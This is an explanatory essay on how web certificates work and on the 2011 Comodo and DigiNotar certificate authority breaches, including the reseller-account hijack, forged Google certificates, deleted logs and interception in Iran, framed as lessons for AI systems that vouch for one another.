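# The 2011 certificate authority compromises at Comodo and DigiNotar, and what they imply for chains of AI vouchers

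## How a browser decides which website it has reached

A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a name, such as a website's domain, and browsers depend on certificates to tell the real Google from an impostor. In 2011 attackers obtained working certificates for Google, Yahoo, Skype and other websites from Comodo and DigiNotar, two companies whose signatures every major browser accepted. Somebody then used one of the DigiNotar certificates to intercept the connections of Google users in Iran, and DigiNotar went bankrupt, as Ruohonen recounts in *An Empirical Survey on the Early Adoption of DNS Certification Authority Authorization* (2018).

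Comodo and DigiNotar were certificate authorities (CAs), organisations whose signature on a certificate is enough for browsers and operating systems to accept it. Anyone who acts on a certificate, such as a browser and its user, is called the relying party. The relying party usually knows nothing about the authority and never sees the checks that precede its signature. In newer arrangements where one AI system vouches for another, whoever relies on the voucher is in much the same position.

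### Why encryption needs a name attached to the key

When a web address begins with "https", the browser and the server encrypt their traffic with the Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol. The server keeps a private key secret and gives a matching public key to anyone who connects. Only the holder of the private key can make a signature that the public key will verify, or read a message encrypted with the public key. The browser and server use this property to set up a shared secret, which they then use to encrypt everything else.

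Encryption keeps eavesdroppers out, but it does not establish who is at the other end of the connection. Suppose a user types mail.google.com and the connection ends at an attacker's machine. The machine sends the attacker's own public key, the browser correctly encrypts the user's password, and the attacker decrypts it.

So the browser needs a reason to believe that the key it has just received is Google's. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the standard that defines certificates for the Internet, addresses this need. A certificate is a data structure that ties a public key to a named subject, and a trusted authority signs the whole structure.

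The signed part of a certificate contains:

- the name of the issuer, that is, the authority that signed it
- the subject's name and public key
- a start date and an end date
- a serial number, which no other certificate from the same issuer may share
- extensions, one of which lists the domain names that the certificate covers

An entry in that list may be a wildcard, such as \*.google.com, which covers mail.google.com, accounts.google.com and every other name one step below google.com. This makes a wildcard certificate for a large company quite valuable to an attacker.

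The authority signs the certificate by running these contents and its private key through an algorithm that produces a short value. Anyone with the authority's public key can confirm that the value matches the contents, and changing a single letter of the domain name breaks the match. Cooper and colleagues point out that this makes it safe to send certificates over untrusted networks and store them on untrusted servers.

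Anyone can connect to Google and save a copy of the certificate its server sends. An impostor can't pass as Google with that copy, because the server must also use the matching private key while the connection is being set up. The impostor therefore needs a certificate that links Google's name to the impostor's own key, and only a certificate authority can issue one.

### One connection to mail.google.com

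When a user opens Gmail, roughly the following happens. It takes a fraction of a second, and the user sees none of it unless a check fails.

1. The computer looks up mail.google.com in the Domain Name System (DNS), the Internet's directory of names and numerical addresses, and the browser connects to the address that comes back.
2. The server sends its certificate, along with any further certificates that link it to an authority the browser already accepts.
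3. The browser compares the name the user asked for with the names in the certificate.
4. It checks that the current date falls between the certificate's start and end dates.
5. It verifies the signature on the server's certificate, then the signature on the certificate of whoever signed that one, and so on up to an entry in its own list of accepted authorities.
6. The server shows that it holds the private key, the two sides settle on a shared secret, and the mail page loads.

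The list in step 5 is the root store. Makers of browsers and operating systems ship it with their software. Each entry is a root certificate, which contains an authority's public key. An authority signs its own root certificate, so the signature is no evidence that the authority can be trusted. Browsers and operating systems accept the root because their makers decided to include it. Cooper and colleagues designed the system for users with limited expertise and attention, and wanted to leave them as little as possible to configure.

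Most chains contain at least one intermediate authority between the root and the website. An intermediate is not in the root store, but browsers accept it because an authority in the store has signed its certificate. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem*, give two reasons for using intermediates: the root's private key can stay offline during daily operation, and an authority can let other organisations sign certificates. They add that an intermediate generally has all the signing powers of the root above it.

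The conditions for an acceptable chain are short enough to write out. Number the certificates from 1, nearest the root, to *n*, the website's own. A technical guide, *Certificate Chain and Certification Path Validation*, restates the standard's conditions as follows:

- a trust anchor (here, an authority in the root store) issued certificate 1
- for every *x* from 1 to *n* − 1, the subject of certificate *x* is the issuer of certificate *x* + 1
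- certificate *n* is the one under examination
- every certificate in the chain was valid at the time in question

With a single intermediate, *n* is 2. The root authority issued the intermediate's certificate, and the intermediate issued the one for mail.google.com. At each step, the browser uses the public key in one certificate to verify the signature on the certificate below it. Another field marks whether a certificate's holder is an authority. Without that field, anyone with an ordinary website certificate could extend the chain and sign certificates for other people's sites.

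These mechanical checks test the certificate's form and the chain of signatures behind it, not whether the authority at the top of the chain had any dealings with Google. In 2011, almost any authority in the trust store could sign a certificate for any domain name.

### What a certificate does not attest

A valid certificate for a domain means that somebody convinced the certificate authority, at some point before it signed, that they controlled the domain. It does not mean that the site is honest, that its owner is solvent, or that nobody has broken into the server. A fraudster who registers a domain that resembles a bank's can get a valid certificate for it, because the fraudster does control that domain.

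The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the minimum rules for authorities that serve the public web, distinguish certificates for which the authority has checked only the domain from those for which it has also checked the identity of an organisation or a person. To check an organisation's identity, the authority can consult a government register or visit the premises, among other methods. Authorities must also have procedures for extra scrutiny of high-risk requests, which may include requests for names that lend themselves to phishing. An identity check does not establish how the applicant will behave.

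The Forum is a voluntary body of certificate authorities and makers of browsers and similar software. Its requirements have force only to the extent that the software makers adopt and enforce them. The Forum adopted the first version on 22 November 2011, after both of that year's breaches, and the mid-2026 version is far more detailed. The description below covers current practice, including several safeguards that did not exist at the time of the attacks.

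### How an applicant proves control of a domain

The authority usually checks that an applicant controls a domain by issuing a challenge. It gives the applicant a random value to put somewhere that only the domain's controller can write, such as the domain's DNS records or a file at a fixed location on the website. If the authority then finds the value there, it concludes that the applicant controls the domain. The value must contain at least 112 bits of randomness, which makes it infeasible to guess, and under most methods it expires within 30 days.

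In an older method, the certificate authority emails the value to an address such as admin@ or webmaster@ followed by the domain, and waits for a reply that contains it. The CA/Browser Forum has discouraged this method since March 2026 and will forbid it from March 2028.

These challenges share a weakness, because the authority looks for the random value over an Internet that an attacker may be able to manipulate. An attacker who can divert the authority's traffic, or feed it false DNS answers, can make it find the value on a machine unconnected to the real site. The Forum therefore requires authorities to repeat the check from several places. Since June 2026, an authority must confirm its result from at least four remote points on the network, each at least 500 kilometres from the others, and may tolerate one disagreement. The points that agree must lie in at least two Internet registry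 regions. This should stop an attacker who has corrupted the routes near one data centre, but it would do less against one who has taken over the domain's actual DNS records.

Proof of control also becomes outdated, because domains change owners. An authority may reuse a domain check for at most 200 days, and a website certificate issued now may last at most 200 days. Both limits will fall in stages, reaching 10 days for checks and 47 days for certificates in March 2029.

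Authorities must also check the DNS for a record in which a domain's owner can name the authorities allowed to issue certificates for it. Ruohonen observes that this helps against mistakes but does little against a break-in, because an intruder inside an authority could presumably skip the check. The same is true of every procedure in this part of the process. They all happen before the certificate is signed, inside the authority or on its behalf, and the browser receives a certificate that looks the same whether or not anyone carried them out. The industry's term for issuing a certificate against the rules is mis-issuance, and the most serious case is a certificate issued to someone who does not control the domain name.

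### Who checks, and who holds the signing key

A certificate authority can have a partner, called a registration authority (RA), check applicants on its behalf. The RA does not hold the signing key. It approves requests, usually through an account on the certificate authority's systems, which then sign the certificates. Anyone who gains control of that account can therefore obtain genuine certificates without access to the key.

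Current rules leave much less room for this. A change that took effect in August 2017 bars an authority from delegating the check of domain control to an outside party. The authority may still let a customer's own staff approve requests for that customer's names, provided it first confirms that each name falls within the domains it has verified for the customer. Outside partners may still check other things, such as a company's identity. The CA/Browser Forum also requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for every account that can directly cause a certificate to be issued.

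An authority keeps its signing key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures internally so that the private key never has to leave it in readable form. The Forum requires this equipment to meet a recognised security standard, such as level 3 of the US government's FIPS 140, and at least two people must take part whenever staff back up or restore a key. Root keys may sign certificates only for intermediates and a few internal purposes, never for an ordinary website, and an authorised person must directly command each signature.

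A hardware module is a good defence against theft of the key but a much weaker one against misuse, since it will sign whatever properly authenticated software submits to it. An intruder who controls that software can obtain valid signatures without removing the key from the module.

### Taking a certificate back

Revocation is an authority's announcement that a certificate it issued should no longer be accepted. The authority can publish a dated, signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, or it can run an Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service, which lets software check a single certificate at the time of use. A list may be hours or days out of date. OCSP can reflect a revocation sooner, but it works only if a response arrives, and many browsers proceed without one.

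### What an interceptor needs besides a certificate

To intercept users' traffic, an attacker who holds a false certificate for Google must also redirect it to a machine the attacker controls. Putting the certificate on a server is not enough, because the DNS still sends users who type mail.google.com to Google.

An attacker can intercept traffic meant for a website in several ways. They can supply false DNS answers, so that the victim's computer looks up mail.google.com and gets the address of the attacker's machine. They can also corrupt the routing between networks, so that traffic for Google's real address is diverted. Whoever operates the victim's network, whether a café, an Internet provider or a state with power over providers, needs neither method because the traffic already passes through their equipment.

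Redirection without a certificate is also not enough. The victim's browser connects to the wrong machine, which cannot produce an acceptable certificate for the name, and the browser shows a warning. A man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker poses as the website to the user and may relay traffic to the real site, requires both redirection and an acceptable certificate. With both in place, the browser completes all its checks and displays the correct address. The attacker's machine decrypts what the user sends, records it, and passes it on to Google over a second encrypted connection, so the user's mail appears as usual.

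To exploit a false certificate, an attacker must also redirect users' traffic, which limits who can do it and makes the attack hard to notice. If an attacker diverts only the users of one provider or country, everyone else still reaches Google and receives its genuine certificate, so a test from outside the affected network would not detect the attack.

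## Comodo, March 2011: one partner's account yields nine certificates

On 15 March 2011 an attacker obtained certificates for Google, Yahoo, Skype, Microsoft and Mozilla websites from Comodo, without controlling any of the sites or accessing Comodo's signing keys. He used the account of a registration authority, one of the partners that checked applicants for Comodo. Much of what follows comes from Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), published eight days later.

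### The attack

The attacker logged in to the partner's account on Comodo's ordering platform and created a new user ID. He then submitted certificate signing requests, each containing a name and the public key to be certified for it. Comodo's system relied on the partner to check requests, so it signed the certificates. According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), all of this happened between 6 and 8 pm. Comodo thought the attacker was well prepared because he seemed to have a list of targets and generated the requests quickly.

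He had nine certificates issued, for these names:

- mail.google.com
- www.google.com
- login.yahoo.com (three certificates)
- login.skype.com
- login.live.com, Microsoft's login page
- addons.mozilla.org, where Firefox users download extensions
- "global trustee"

The last of these is not a domain, although Comodo counted it as one of seven. No one could have used this certificate to impersonate a website, and Comodo did not explain why the attacker wanted it.

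An internal check at Comodo caught the certificates within hours, and the company revoked them all. Writing for Comodo in *The Recent RA Compromise*, Hallam-Baker (2011) said that the attacker was still using the account when the company suspended it and may have planned to target more domains. An analyst at the security firm Sophos called the detection a fluke, arguing that the attacker had given himself away by creating a new account. Comodo's chief executive, Melih Abdulhayoglu, rejected this in an interview for *Fake SSL Certificate Incident Highlights Flaws in DNS* (Rashid, 2011), but would not describe the safeguards that had worked.

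Of the nine certificates, Comodo was certain the attacker had collected one, which was among the three for login.yahoo.com. It appeared on a server at an Iranian IP address. When somebody first tested it, Comodo's OCSP service reported it as revoked, and the server soon stopped responding. Apart from tests by Comodo and the companies it had warned, Comodo saw two OCSP queries about the nine certificates, one from the attacker's IP address and one from an address very close to it.

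This is decent but not conclusive evidence that nobody used the certificates against the public. OCSP traffic shows that a certificate is in use only if the victim's browser can reach the authority, and an attacker who intercepts the victim's connections can also block that query. Mozilla acknowledged this, but said that neither it nor Comodo had found signs of such blocking in Iran or anywhere else.

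### How the attacker got the password

On 23 March Hallam-Baker reported that the attacker had the username and password of a partner in Southern Europe, and that somebody had broken into the partner's accounts with other companies at about the same time. Comodo did not yet know how this had happened.

A much fuller explanation came within days from a person calling himself ComodoHacker, who posted messages on Pastebin, a website for sharing text. The copy of his first message in The Hacker News' *Comodo Hacker* (2011) identifies the partner through two Italian websites, InstantSSL.it and GlobalTrust.it. The GitHub user toufik-airane has preserved a longer set of the messages, in which he describes the break-in roughly as follows:

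1. He looked for weaknesses at several large authorities, did not find enough to get certificates signed, and turned to their resellers.
2. He took full control of the Italian partner's web server. He later said that he got in by SQL injection, which means entering database commands into a website that passes them on unchecked, as Softpedia's *Comodo Hacker Claims SQL Injection Used to Hack Reseller* reported.
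3. On the server he found TrustDLL.dll, a program file for sending orders to Comodo. He converted it back into readable source code, and the username and password for the partner's Comodo account were inside.
4. The file dated from 2007 and no longer matched Comodo's ordering interface. He wrote his own code, generated the requests and submitted them, all in 10 to 15 minutes.

He also claimed that the partner's staff noticed him and locked him out. He said he returned two days later, wiped the logs and backups, and left a note on the screen that read "SURPRISE!" If this is true, he destroyed much of the evidence an investigator would have needed to check the rest of his story.

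Outsiders could verify that ComodoHacker had the private key for one of the fraudulent certificates. He published the key, and Netcraft's *Comodo hacker releases Mozilla certificate* confirmed that it belonged to the certificate for addons.mozilla.org. Robert Graham, who ran the security firm Errata Security, also checked it. His *Verifying the Comodo Hacker's key* (2011) pointed out that an applicant never sends the private key to the authority, so even Comodo should not have had it. The key could still have passed to a friend or another intruder. Markham (2011) drew about the right conclusion for Mozilla in *Compromised Comodo SSL certificates put users at risk*, that the man "either did it, or is part of the group that did it."

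The program code he posted is weaker evidence. Graham, who broke into clients' systems for a living to test them, wrote in Errata Security's *The Comodo hacker releases his manifesto* (2011) that the method was credible. His team regularly recovered passwords from compiled programs, usually in under five minutes. But one of his readers objected that Comodo had published documentation for its ordering interface years before, so anybody could have written plausible code. Graham agreed that only Comodo could confirm the precise details, and Comodo's incident report does not discuss them.

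### A government or one hacker

Comodo concluded that this was "likely to be a state-driven attack" and gave five reasons: the attack came mainly from Iranian addresses, the targets were communication services rather than banks, the attacker had worked with "clinical accuracy", Iran's government had recently attacked other encrypted channels, and nobody could use the certificates without control of the DNS. Abdulhayoglu blamed the Iranian government outright, but told Rashid, "This is my opinion. I don't have proof."

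ComodoHacker replied that he was 21, Iranian, and had acted alone.

The DNS argument is the weakest of Comodo's five. An interceptor has to redirect traffic, but the operator of a café's wireless network can do that, and the person who obtains a certificate need not be the person who uses it. The Iranian IP addresses are weak evidence too, and Hallam-Baker warned that the attacker might have laid a false trail. Comodo also cited the attack's clinical accuracy, but three certificates for the same Yahoo address could equally suggest fumbling.

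Peter Gutmann, a security researcher at the University of Auckland, thought a hobbyist would have behaved in much the same way. He wrote that if he had found a way into a certificate authority, he too would have requested a few certificates for famous sites and put one on a test server to see whether browsers accepted it. He posted this argument to Mozilla's security policy mailing list, in a discussion started by Schultze (2011) and titled *Web Browsers and Comodo Announce A Successful Certificate Authority Attack*.

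The choice of targets is harder to explain. Mikko Hyppönen of the security company F-Secure asked why a lone hacker who could get any certificate he liked would go after login.live.com instead of paypal.com. Graham answered that the man had been solving a puzzle. The hacker said he had set out to break RSA, a widely used encryption method, and had ended up forging certificates instead. Graham took this to mean that he had no plans for them. That reading does not fit ComodoHacker's messages very well. He threatened Iranian dissident movements by name and told them they would have no privacy on the Internet while he lived, which suggests at least some interest in reading their mail.

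ComodoHacker probably took part in the attack, but the evidence does not show whether anyone directed or paid him. A patriotic individual who intended to hand the certificates to his government would fit the known facts about as well as either competing story. DW's *Compromised connections*, based on an exchange of messages with him, could not confirm where he was or what he had done. *DigiNotar Hacker Comes Out* (Mikko, 2011) reported that the same Pastebin account was used in September to claim responsibility for the DigiNotar breach.

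### What Comodo had delegated

Comodo stressed that nobody had broken into its infrastructure or the hardware modules that held its keys. Nobody has produced evidence to the contrary, but intact keys did not prevent the certificates from being wrongly issued. Gutmann observed that an authority could connect its hardware module to a public web server, sign whatever anyone submitted in any name, and still truthfully report that its keys were safe.

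The failure was in the checking, which Comodo had left to the partner. Robin Alden, Comodo's chief technology officer, explained the arrangement on the Mozilla list on 29 March. For most partners, Comodo ran its own email test of domain control, using an address at the domain or in its public registration record. Just under 9% of its registration authorities, including the breached partner, could place orders without this test. Comodo let this partner do its own checks because the partner did them well, had a close relationship with a small number of customers, and spoke their language. Comodo also had a check for requests involving high-value targets, but had switched it off for a small number of partner accounts.

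Alden said that Comodo had prepared for partners who did their checks badly or tried to avoid them, but had not thought enough about an attacker taking over a partner entirely. The partner's diligence then offers no protection, because the attacker skips the check and tells Comodo that it is done. The attacker could not so easily have answered an email sent to an address at google.com. Eddy Nigg of StartCom, a competing authority, argued that Comodo's own test would most likely have stopped the attack.

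Comodo had some warning of this. After complaints in 2008 about certificates issued through a partner, it told Mozilla it had built its own domain test into partners' ordering "in the vast majority of cases". Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson, who handled authorities' applications to join its root store, now asked why the test had not covered this partner. Steve Schultze asked why Mozilla had not made sure Comodo had fixed a problem that everyone had understood for three years. Both questions were reasonable, but Alden's 9% figure is an answer only to Wilson's question about Comodo, not to Schultze's about Mozilla.

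Comodo had also issued the nine certificates directly from a root, with no intermediate authority, which made the damage harder to contain. If each partner's certificates had come from a separate intermediate, browser makers could have rejected all of one partner's certificates without affecting the rest. Instead, Mozilla had to choose between blocking certificates one at a time and distrusting a root that many legitimate websites depended on.

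### The attempt of 26 March and the new controls

On 26 March someone tried again through another reseller's account, and Comodo believed it was the same attacker. The attempt produced no certificates, which Comodo credited to the controls it had introduced after the first attack.

For two days the second attempt looked more serious. On 29 March, Alden wrote that an attacker had compromised two more registration authority accounts. ComodoHacker had just boasted that he "owned 3" of Comodo's resellers, and Netcraft's *Two further Comodo RA accounts compromised* reported both statements together. These two accounts and the partner compromised on 15 March would make three. But on 31 March Comodo announced that one of the two new cases was only a reseller's login error. This removed most of the apparent support for ComodoHacker's claim, although he may have broken into partners that never noticed.

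Alden listed the main changes:

- Every order from a partner had to pass Comodo's own domain test, or else Comodo had to check the partner's validation.
- The check for high-value targets applied to all orders, and Comodo was removing the option to switch it off.
- Partners would be able to log in only from approved network addresses and with a hardware token as well as a password. Until all of them had tokens, Comodo would review all of their validation work.
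- Comodo would stop issuing directly from its roots, and would later give each partner its own intermediate.

The domain test probably matters most, because it does not depend on the partner's security. The tokens drew criticism in a second discussion on the Mozilla list, *Comodo Says Two More RAs Compromised*, started by Ross (2011). Jean-Marc Desperrier pointed out that an intruder who controls a partner's server also controls any token plugged into it. A token helps only if a person approves each request by hand. Another participant, Andy Isaacson, was torn even about manual approval. He expected to make mistakes himself after years of approving routine requests, but he thought fully automated systems were "ripe for exploitation by bored teenagers".

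### Eight days before the public knew

Comodo informed Mozilla at 9.47 pm GMT on 16 March, and says it immediately contacted the other principal browser makers and the owners of the domains. It told the public on 23 March. In the meantime, browser makers prepared updates with built-in blocklists, which reject particular certificates by serial number. Revocation would not have protected the people most at risk, because an interceptor could block their OCSP queries. Gutmann (2011), in *SSL CA compromise in the wild*, remarked that, as far as he knew, every browser maker had built in a block, so none of them trusted revocation to deal with such certificates.

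Google was the quickest to respond. At 00:48 UTC on 17 March, three hours after Mozilla got the news, it added six serial numbers to the public source code of Chromium, the project on which Chrome is based. A Chrome update followed about twelve hours later. The list lacked the Skype certificate and two of the three for Yahoo, which Google added in later patches. Mozilla's updates of 22 March blocked all nine certificates and a tenth that Comodo had issued to Mozilla for testing.

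Jacob Appelbaum, a researcher at the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing, noticed the Chromium change the same evening. He describes his investigation in Tor Project's *Detecting Certificate Authority compromises and web browser collusion* (2011). A serial number does not show who issued a certificate, so Appelbaum wrote a program called crlwatch, collected almost all of the authorities' published revocation lists, and searched them for the numbers in the two browsers' code. Some of Mozilla's numbers seemed to be missing until he realised that its code put two zeros in front of them. All the matches were in lists from a single issuer in Comodo's hierarchy, which had revoked the certificates on 15 March. He inferred that an attacker had somehow compromised the issuer, and that browser makers knew about it.

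Appelbaum took this to Google and Mozilla. Mozilla was concerned about disclosure, so he offered to keep quiet until 22 March, the release date of Firefox 4, and Mozilla accepted. Mozilla then relayed a request for one more day so that Microsoft could finish its update. Appelbaum considered himself free to publish once Mozilla had posted its own notice.

Appelbaum criticised Comodo for waiting eight days to disclose evidence of a targeted attack. He argued that if the attacker was after particular people, they might have been harmed before any update reached them. He also objected that Comodo had chosen whom to warn. Comodo had not warned the Tor Project, which distributes a browser to people who may be under surveillance.

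Mozilla had kept quiet because it feared that attackers who learned of the discovery would block its security updates, and because it knew that the obvious advice to users, to require an OCSP response or distrust Comodo, would stop many legitimate websites from working. The fear about updates looks weak in hindsight, since Mozilla thought the attacker knew about the revocation and Google's list had been public since 17 March. On 25 March Mozilla called its silence "the wrong decision" and said it should have told users sooner about the threat, the possible precautions and their side effects.

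A better argument for coordinated disclosure concerns what authorities will do after the next breach. Wilson pointed out that Comodo had already caught and revoked the certificates, and that saying nothing to browser makers would have been much easier. An authority that expects punishment for coming forward has a reason to stay silent. Schultze replied that leniency encourages authorities to neglect their checks, because they assume a public admission will spare them punishment. Comodo's root, which the digital rights group EFF called "too big to fail", stayed in browsers. Browser makers need authorities to come forward and to know which certificates they have signed. Gutmann pointed out in an exchange with Appelbaum (2011), in *SSL CA compromise in the wild*, that a blocklist can cover only the certificates that an authority knows it has issued.

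## DigiNotar, summer 2011: from a breached web server to intercepted Gmail

Comodo could give browser makers the serial numbers of all nine certificates its attacker had obtained. Three months later an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, which could never compile a complete list of the certificates its intruder had obtained. One certificate missing from its records was for \*.google.com. In August 2011 somebody used it to intercept the connections of Google users at roughly 300,000 Internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

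DigiNotar began in 1998 as a notarial partnership. It sold ordinary website certificates, and browsers included its root certificate in their root stores. It also issued certificates for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's own system. Services such as vehicle and property registration relied on PKIoverheid.

Most of the evidence comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar called in on 30 August, two days after the interception came to light. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011) presented Fox-IT's first findings within a week. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave a full account a year later, based on some 400 disk images from 265 systems. The investigators were short of time and left some machines unexamined, so a few steps are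 missing from the account.

### From the web servers to the signing servers

DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments separated by a firewall. The public web servers were in an outer segment, and many of the staff's systems were in an office segment. The servers that ran the certificate authorities were in an inner segment that nobody could reach directly from the Internet. The intruder got from the outer segment to the inner one in two weeks.

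In the early hours of 17 June the intruder took over two of the web servers. Both ran an outdated version of DotNetNuke, a program for managing websites, with publicly known security holes. On each server the intruder left a script that let anyone who knew its address upload and download files through the website. The intruder used these scripts to bring in tools and take out data. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recovered the names of 125 files transferred this way.

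Later that day the intruder reached a database server in the office segment. The firewall allowed the web server to connect to it, and a configuration file on the web server contained the login in plain text. The password was the username followed by "12345!". The investigators concluded that the intruder had used a password found on the web server, but also listed this as an open question. From the database server the intruder looked for other passwords and obtained the scrambled copy of one administrator's password, which was weak enough to recover by repeated guessing.

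On 29 June the intruder began to scan other parts of the network, and the firewall blocked many of these attempts. At 1.16 am on 1 July, a workstation in the innermost segment started probing its neighbours. The firewall did not record traffic within a segment, but the probe left a trace because it also touched the firewall. Nobody examined that workstation, and how the intruder got into the segment remains unknown. Less than a day later the intruder was working on one of the certificate authority servers through a remote desktop session. The firewall let the connection pass because it ran through the port that encrypted web traffic normally uses.

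The intruder first tried to sign certificates on the evening of 2 July, but the attempts failed. The intruder seems to have spent the next week learning DigiNotar's software. One program crashed in the middle of the night, and between 7 and 9 July somebody reissued old, genuine requests, including one for a Dutch municipality. The intruder also wrote scripts in a specialised language used by the certificate software, and issued the first forged certificate, for \*.google.com, at 1.05 pm on Sunday 10 July.

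Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed certificate authorities. Their table of compromised machines lists only six of them, omitting one that served the Dutch bar association and one for tests, probably because they lacked specific traces on those two. Prins had already explained that the servers all belonged to a single Windows domain, so one administrator's name and password gave access to all of them. He also found no antivirus software on the servers he investigated, and the most critical ones contained malicious programs that such software would normally detect.

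DigiNotar had taken more care over physical access. To reach the signing servers, staff had to pass a hand scanner, enter a PIN and go through interlocking doors. Two people had to approve a request before an employee in a separate room sent it for signing. But the signing was automatic, and someone operating the server over the network could start it without entering the room or getting approval.

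### Why hardware did not protect the keys

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, and the investigators did not report that any key had left it. An employee activated a key by inserting a smartcard into the module and entering a PIN. After that, the module would sign for an intruder just as it would for an employee.

The protection therefore depended on how long each key stayed active. DigiNotar could not produce a record of when staff had inserted or removed the smartcards. The module kept its own log, but the log disappeared whenever somebody switched the module off, and DigiNotar had not followed the manufacturer's advice to store a copy elsewhere.

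Hoogstraaten and colleagues used the server logs to infer which keys the intruder could have used. An authority can sign its regular list of revoked certificates only while its key is active. On six of the eight servers, the software was producing these lists automatically, so the keys involved must also have been available to the intruder for signing fraudulent certificates.

One authority, which issued certificates for electronic payments in shops, probably escaped. The intruder had been on its server and installed a password-cracking tool there, but DigiNotar said that the authority's smartcard had stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. If so, the intruder could not have obtained a signature. This is the best evidence in the case that hardware protection can work, although it rests on DigiNotar's word. The drawback is that an authority cannot issue anything to its customers while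 its key is locked away.

### What the logs could not rule out

DigiNotar needed to know which authorities had issued forged certificates, and whether the government's were among them. The certificate software kept detailed logs, but on servers that the intruder controlled, and DigiNotar had no copy on a separate, secure machine. With full administrative rights, the intruder could delete entries, replace a log with an earlier version or stop the logging.

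There are signs of tampering with DigiNotar's records. On the server that issued government certificates, logging stopped at 2.13 am on 2 July and resumed eight hours later. On the server that produced most of the forged certificates, logging stopped for six and a half hours after the first large batch. The logs also recorded more forged certificates than the software's database contained, so somebody must have deleted records from the database.

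Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that suspicious entries gave some indication of what the intruder had done, but that their absence did not rule out further activity. They described how an intruder could leave no trace by backing up the database and logs, issuing certificates, and then restoring the backup.

The software did sign blocks of its logs so that staff could detect changes, and only two files failed the check. But a signature cannot show what happened while logging was off. In his first report, Prins noted that the logs on the government server passed the check and that he had found no deleted files there. The final report was less reassuring because it added the eight-hour gap, and the investigators never explained two serial numbers on that server that matched no known certificate.

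They found 236 such serial numbers on four servers. Of these, 203 were on the server with most of the known forgeries. Because 198 log entries on that server also lacked a matching certificate, many of the 203 serial numbers probably belonged to forgeries already counted. The other 33 were on servers whose logs showed no forged certificates. They might be the result of software errors, abandoned requests or unidentified forgeries.

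Certificates from before the break-in were also suspect. The investigators thought the software might be able to issue a certificate that had the same serial number and dates as a genuine one and differed only in its key, so a forgery could appear to be years old. They concluded that nobody could still rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, whatever its date.

### What the intruder issued

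The investigators identified 531 certificates in the logs as forged. The Relation-CA server ran certificate authorities for some of DigiNotar's large customers, and the Public-CA server ran those for general website certificates.

| When | Server | Forged certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 1.05 pm to 11.35 pm | Relation-CA | 85 |
| 10 July, 7.55 pm to 11.55 pm | Public-CA | 198 |
| 18 July, 4.19 pm | Public-CA | 124 |
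| 20 July, 8.56 am | Public-CA | 124 |
| Total | | 531 |

The true total may be higher than 531, because Hoogstraaten and colleagues recognised the forgeries by their conspicuous names and would have missed a certificate for an obscure company. However, there were fewer targets than certificates. Each certificate has a distinguished name, a set of fields that can include an organisation, a place and a country. Most software relied on one of these fields, the common name, which for a website is its domain. The 531 certificates had 140 different distinguished names and only 53 different common names. According to DigiNotar, the last batch merely repeated the one before.

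The common names fall into several groups, with the number of certificates in brackets:

- mail, messaging and social networks, such as \*.google.com (26), \*.skype.com (22), login.yahoo.com (19), twitter.com (18) and www.facebook.com (14)
- sources of software and remote access, such as addons.mozilla.org (17), secure.logmein.com (17) and \*.torproject.org (14)
- intelligence services, including www.cia.gov (25), Britain's www.sis.gov.uk (10) and Israel's www.mossad.gov.il (5)
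- sites with an Iranian audience, such as www.balatarin.com (16), where users share and discuss links
- rival authorities, such as "Thawte Root CA" (45), "Equifax Root CA" (40), "VeriSign Root CA" (21) and "Comodo Root CA" (20)
- \*.\*.com and \*.\*.org (one each)

The last two were the broadest. In software lenient enough to accept a double wildcard, \*.\*.com would cover www.google.com, www.paypal.com and every other address of that form.

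The 187 certificates in the names of rival authorities were probably less dangerous than they look, because having "VeriSign" in a certificate does not give its holder VeriSign's powers. The investigators recovered 333 of the 531 certificates, and none of those had the field that marks its holder as an authority. They could not rule out that the intruder had made others with it, and they warned that some software might ignore the field.

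The Comodo attacker's much shorter list had also included the Google, Yahoo, Skype, Microsoft and Mozilla names. Someone who wanted to read Iranians' mail and messages would have reason to target most of the communication services and the Iranian sites. The CIA and Mossad certificates are harder to explain. They could have helped identify visitors to those sites, or been trophies.

### The clean-up that missed one certificate

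DigiNotar had an automated test that compared the certificates it had issued with its back-office records, but the test had not been working. When it came back into service on 19 July, nine days after the first forgery, it showed certificates with no matching records, and staff began to look for more.

The next morning they started the console on Public-CA, found the server issuing forged certificates, and shut it down. They also found a script with a message from the intruder. Prins reports that DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates on 19 July, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July.

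Those figures add up to 332, exactly the number of forged certificates that Hoogstraaten and colleagues later recovered from the databases. It looks as though DigiNotar revoked every forgery its databases still contained, and missed those whose records the intruder had deleted. The \*.google.com certificate that appeared in the August interception was one of these. Its serial number survived only in a deleted file, which Fox-IT recovered afterwards. (In his timeline Prins has DigiNotar revoking a \*.google.com certificate on 29 July. This is almost certainly a slip for 29 August.)

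DigiNotar also underestimated how far the intruder had got. On 25 July it consulted the security firm that regularly tested and audited its systems. Two days later the firm reported that the intruder had administrative rights on the outer web servers and two of the certificate authority servers. On 28 July staff learned that somebody at an Iranian IP address had been checking the status of a forged certificate. Even so, by the end of July DigiNotar believed it had contained the incident.

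DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists this failure first among three major issues. Comodo had informed Mozilla the day after its attack. If DigiNotar had sent a similar warning in July, it could not have included the missing serial number, but browser makers could have stopped accepting all of DigiNotar's certificates two weeks before the mass interception began.

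### How an unknown certificate came to be "good"

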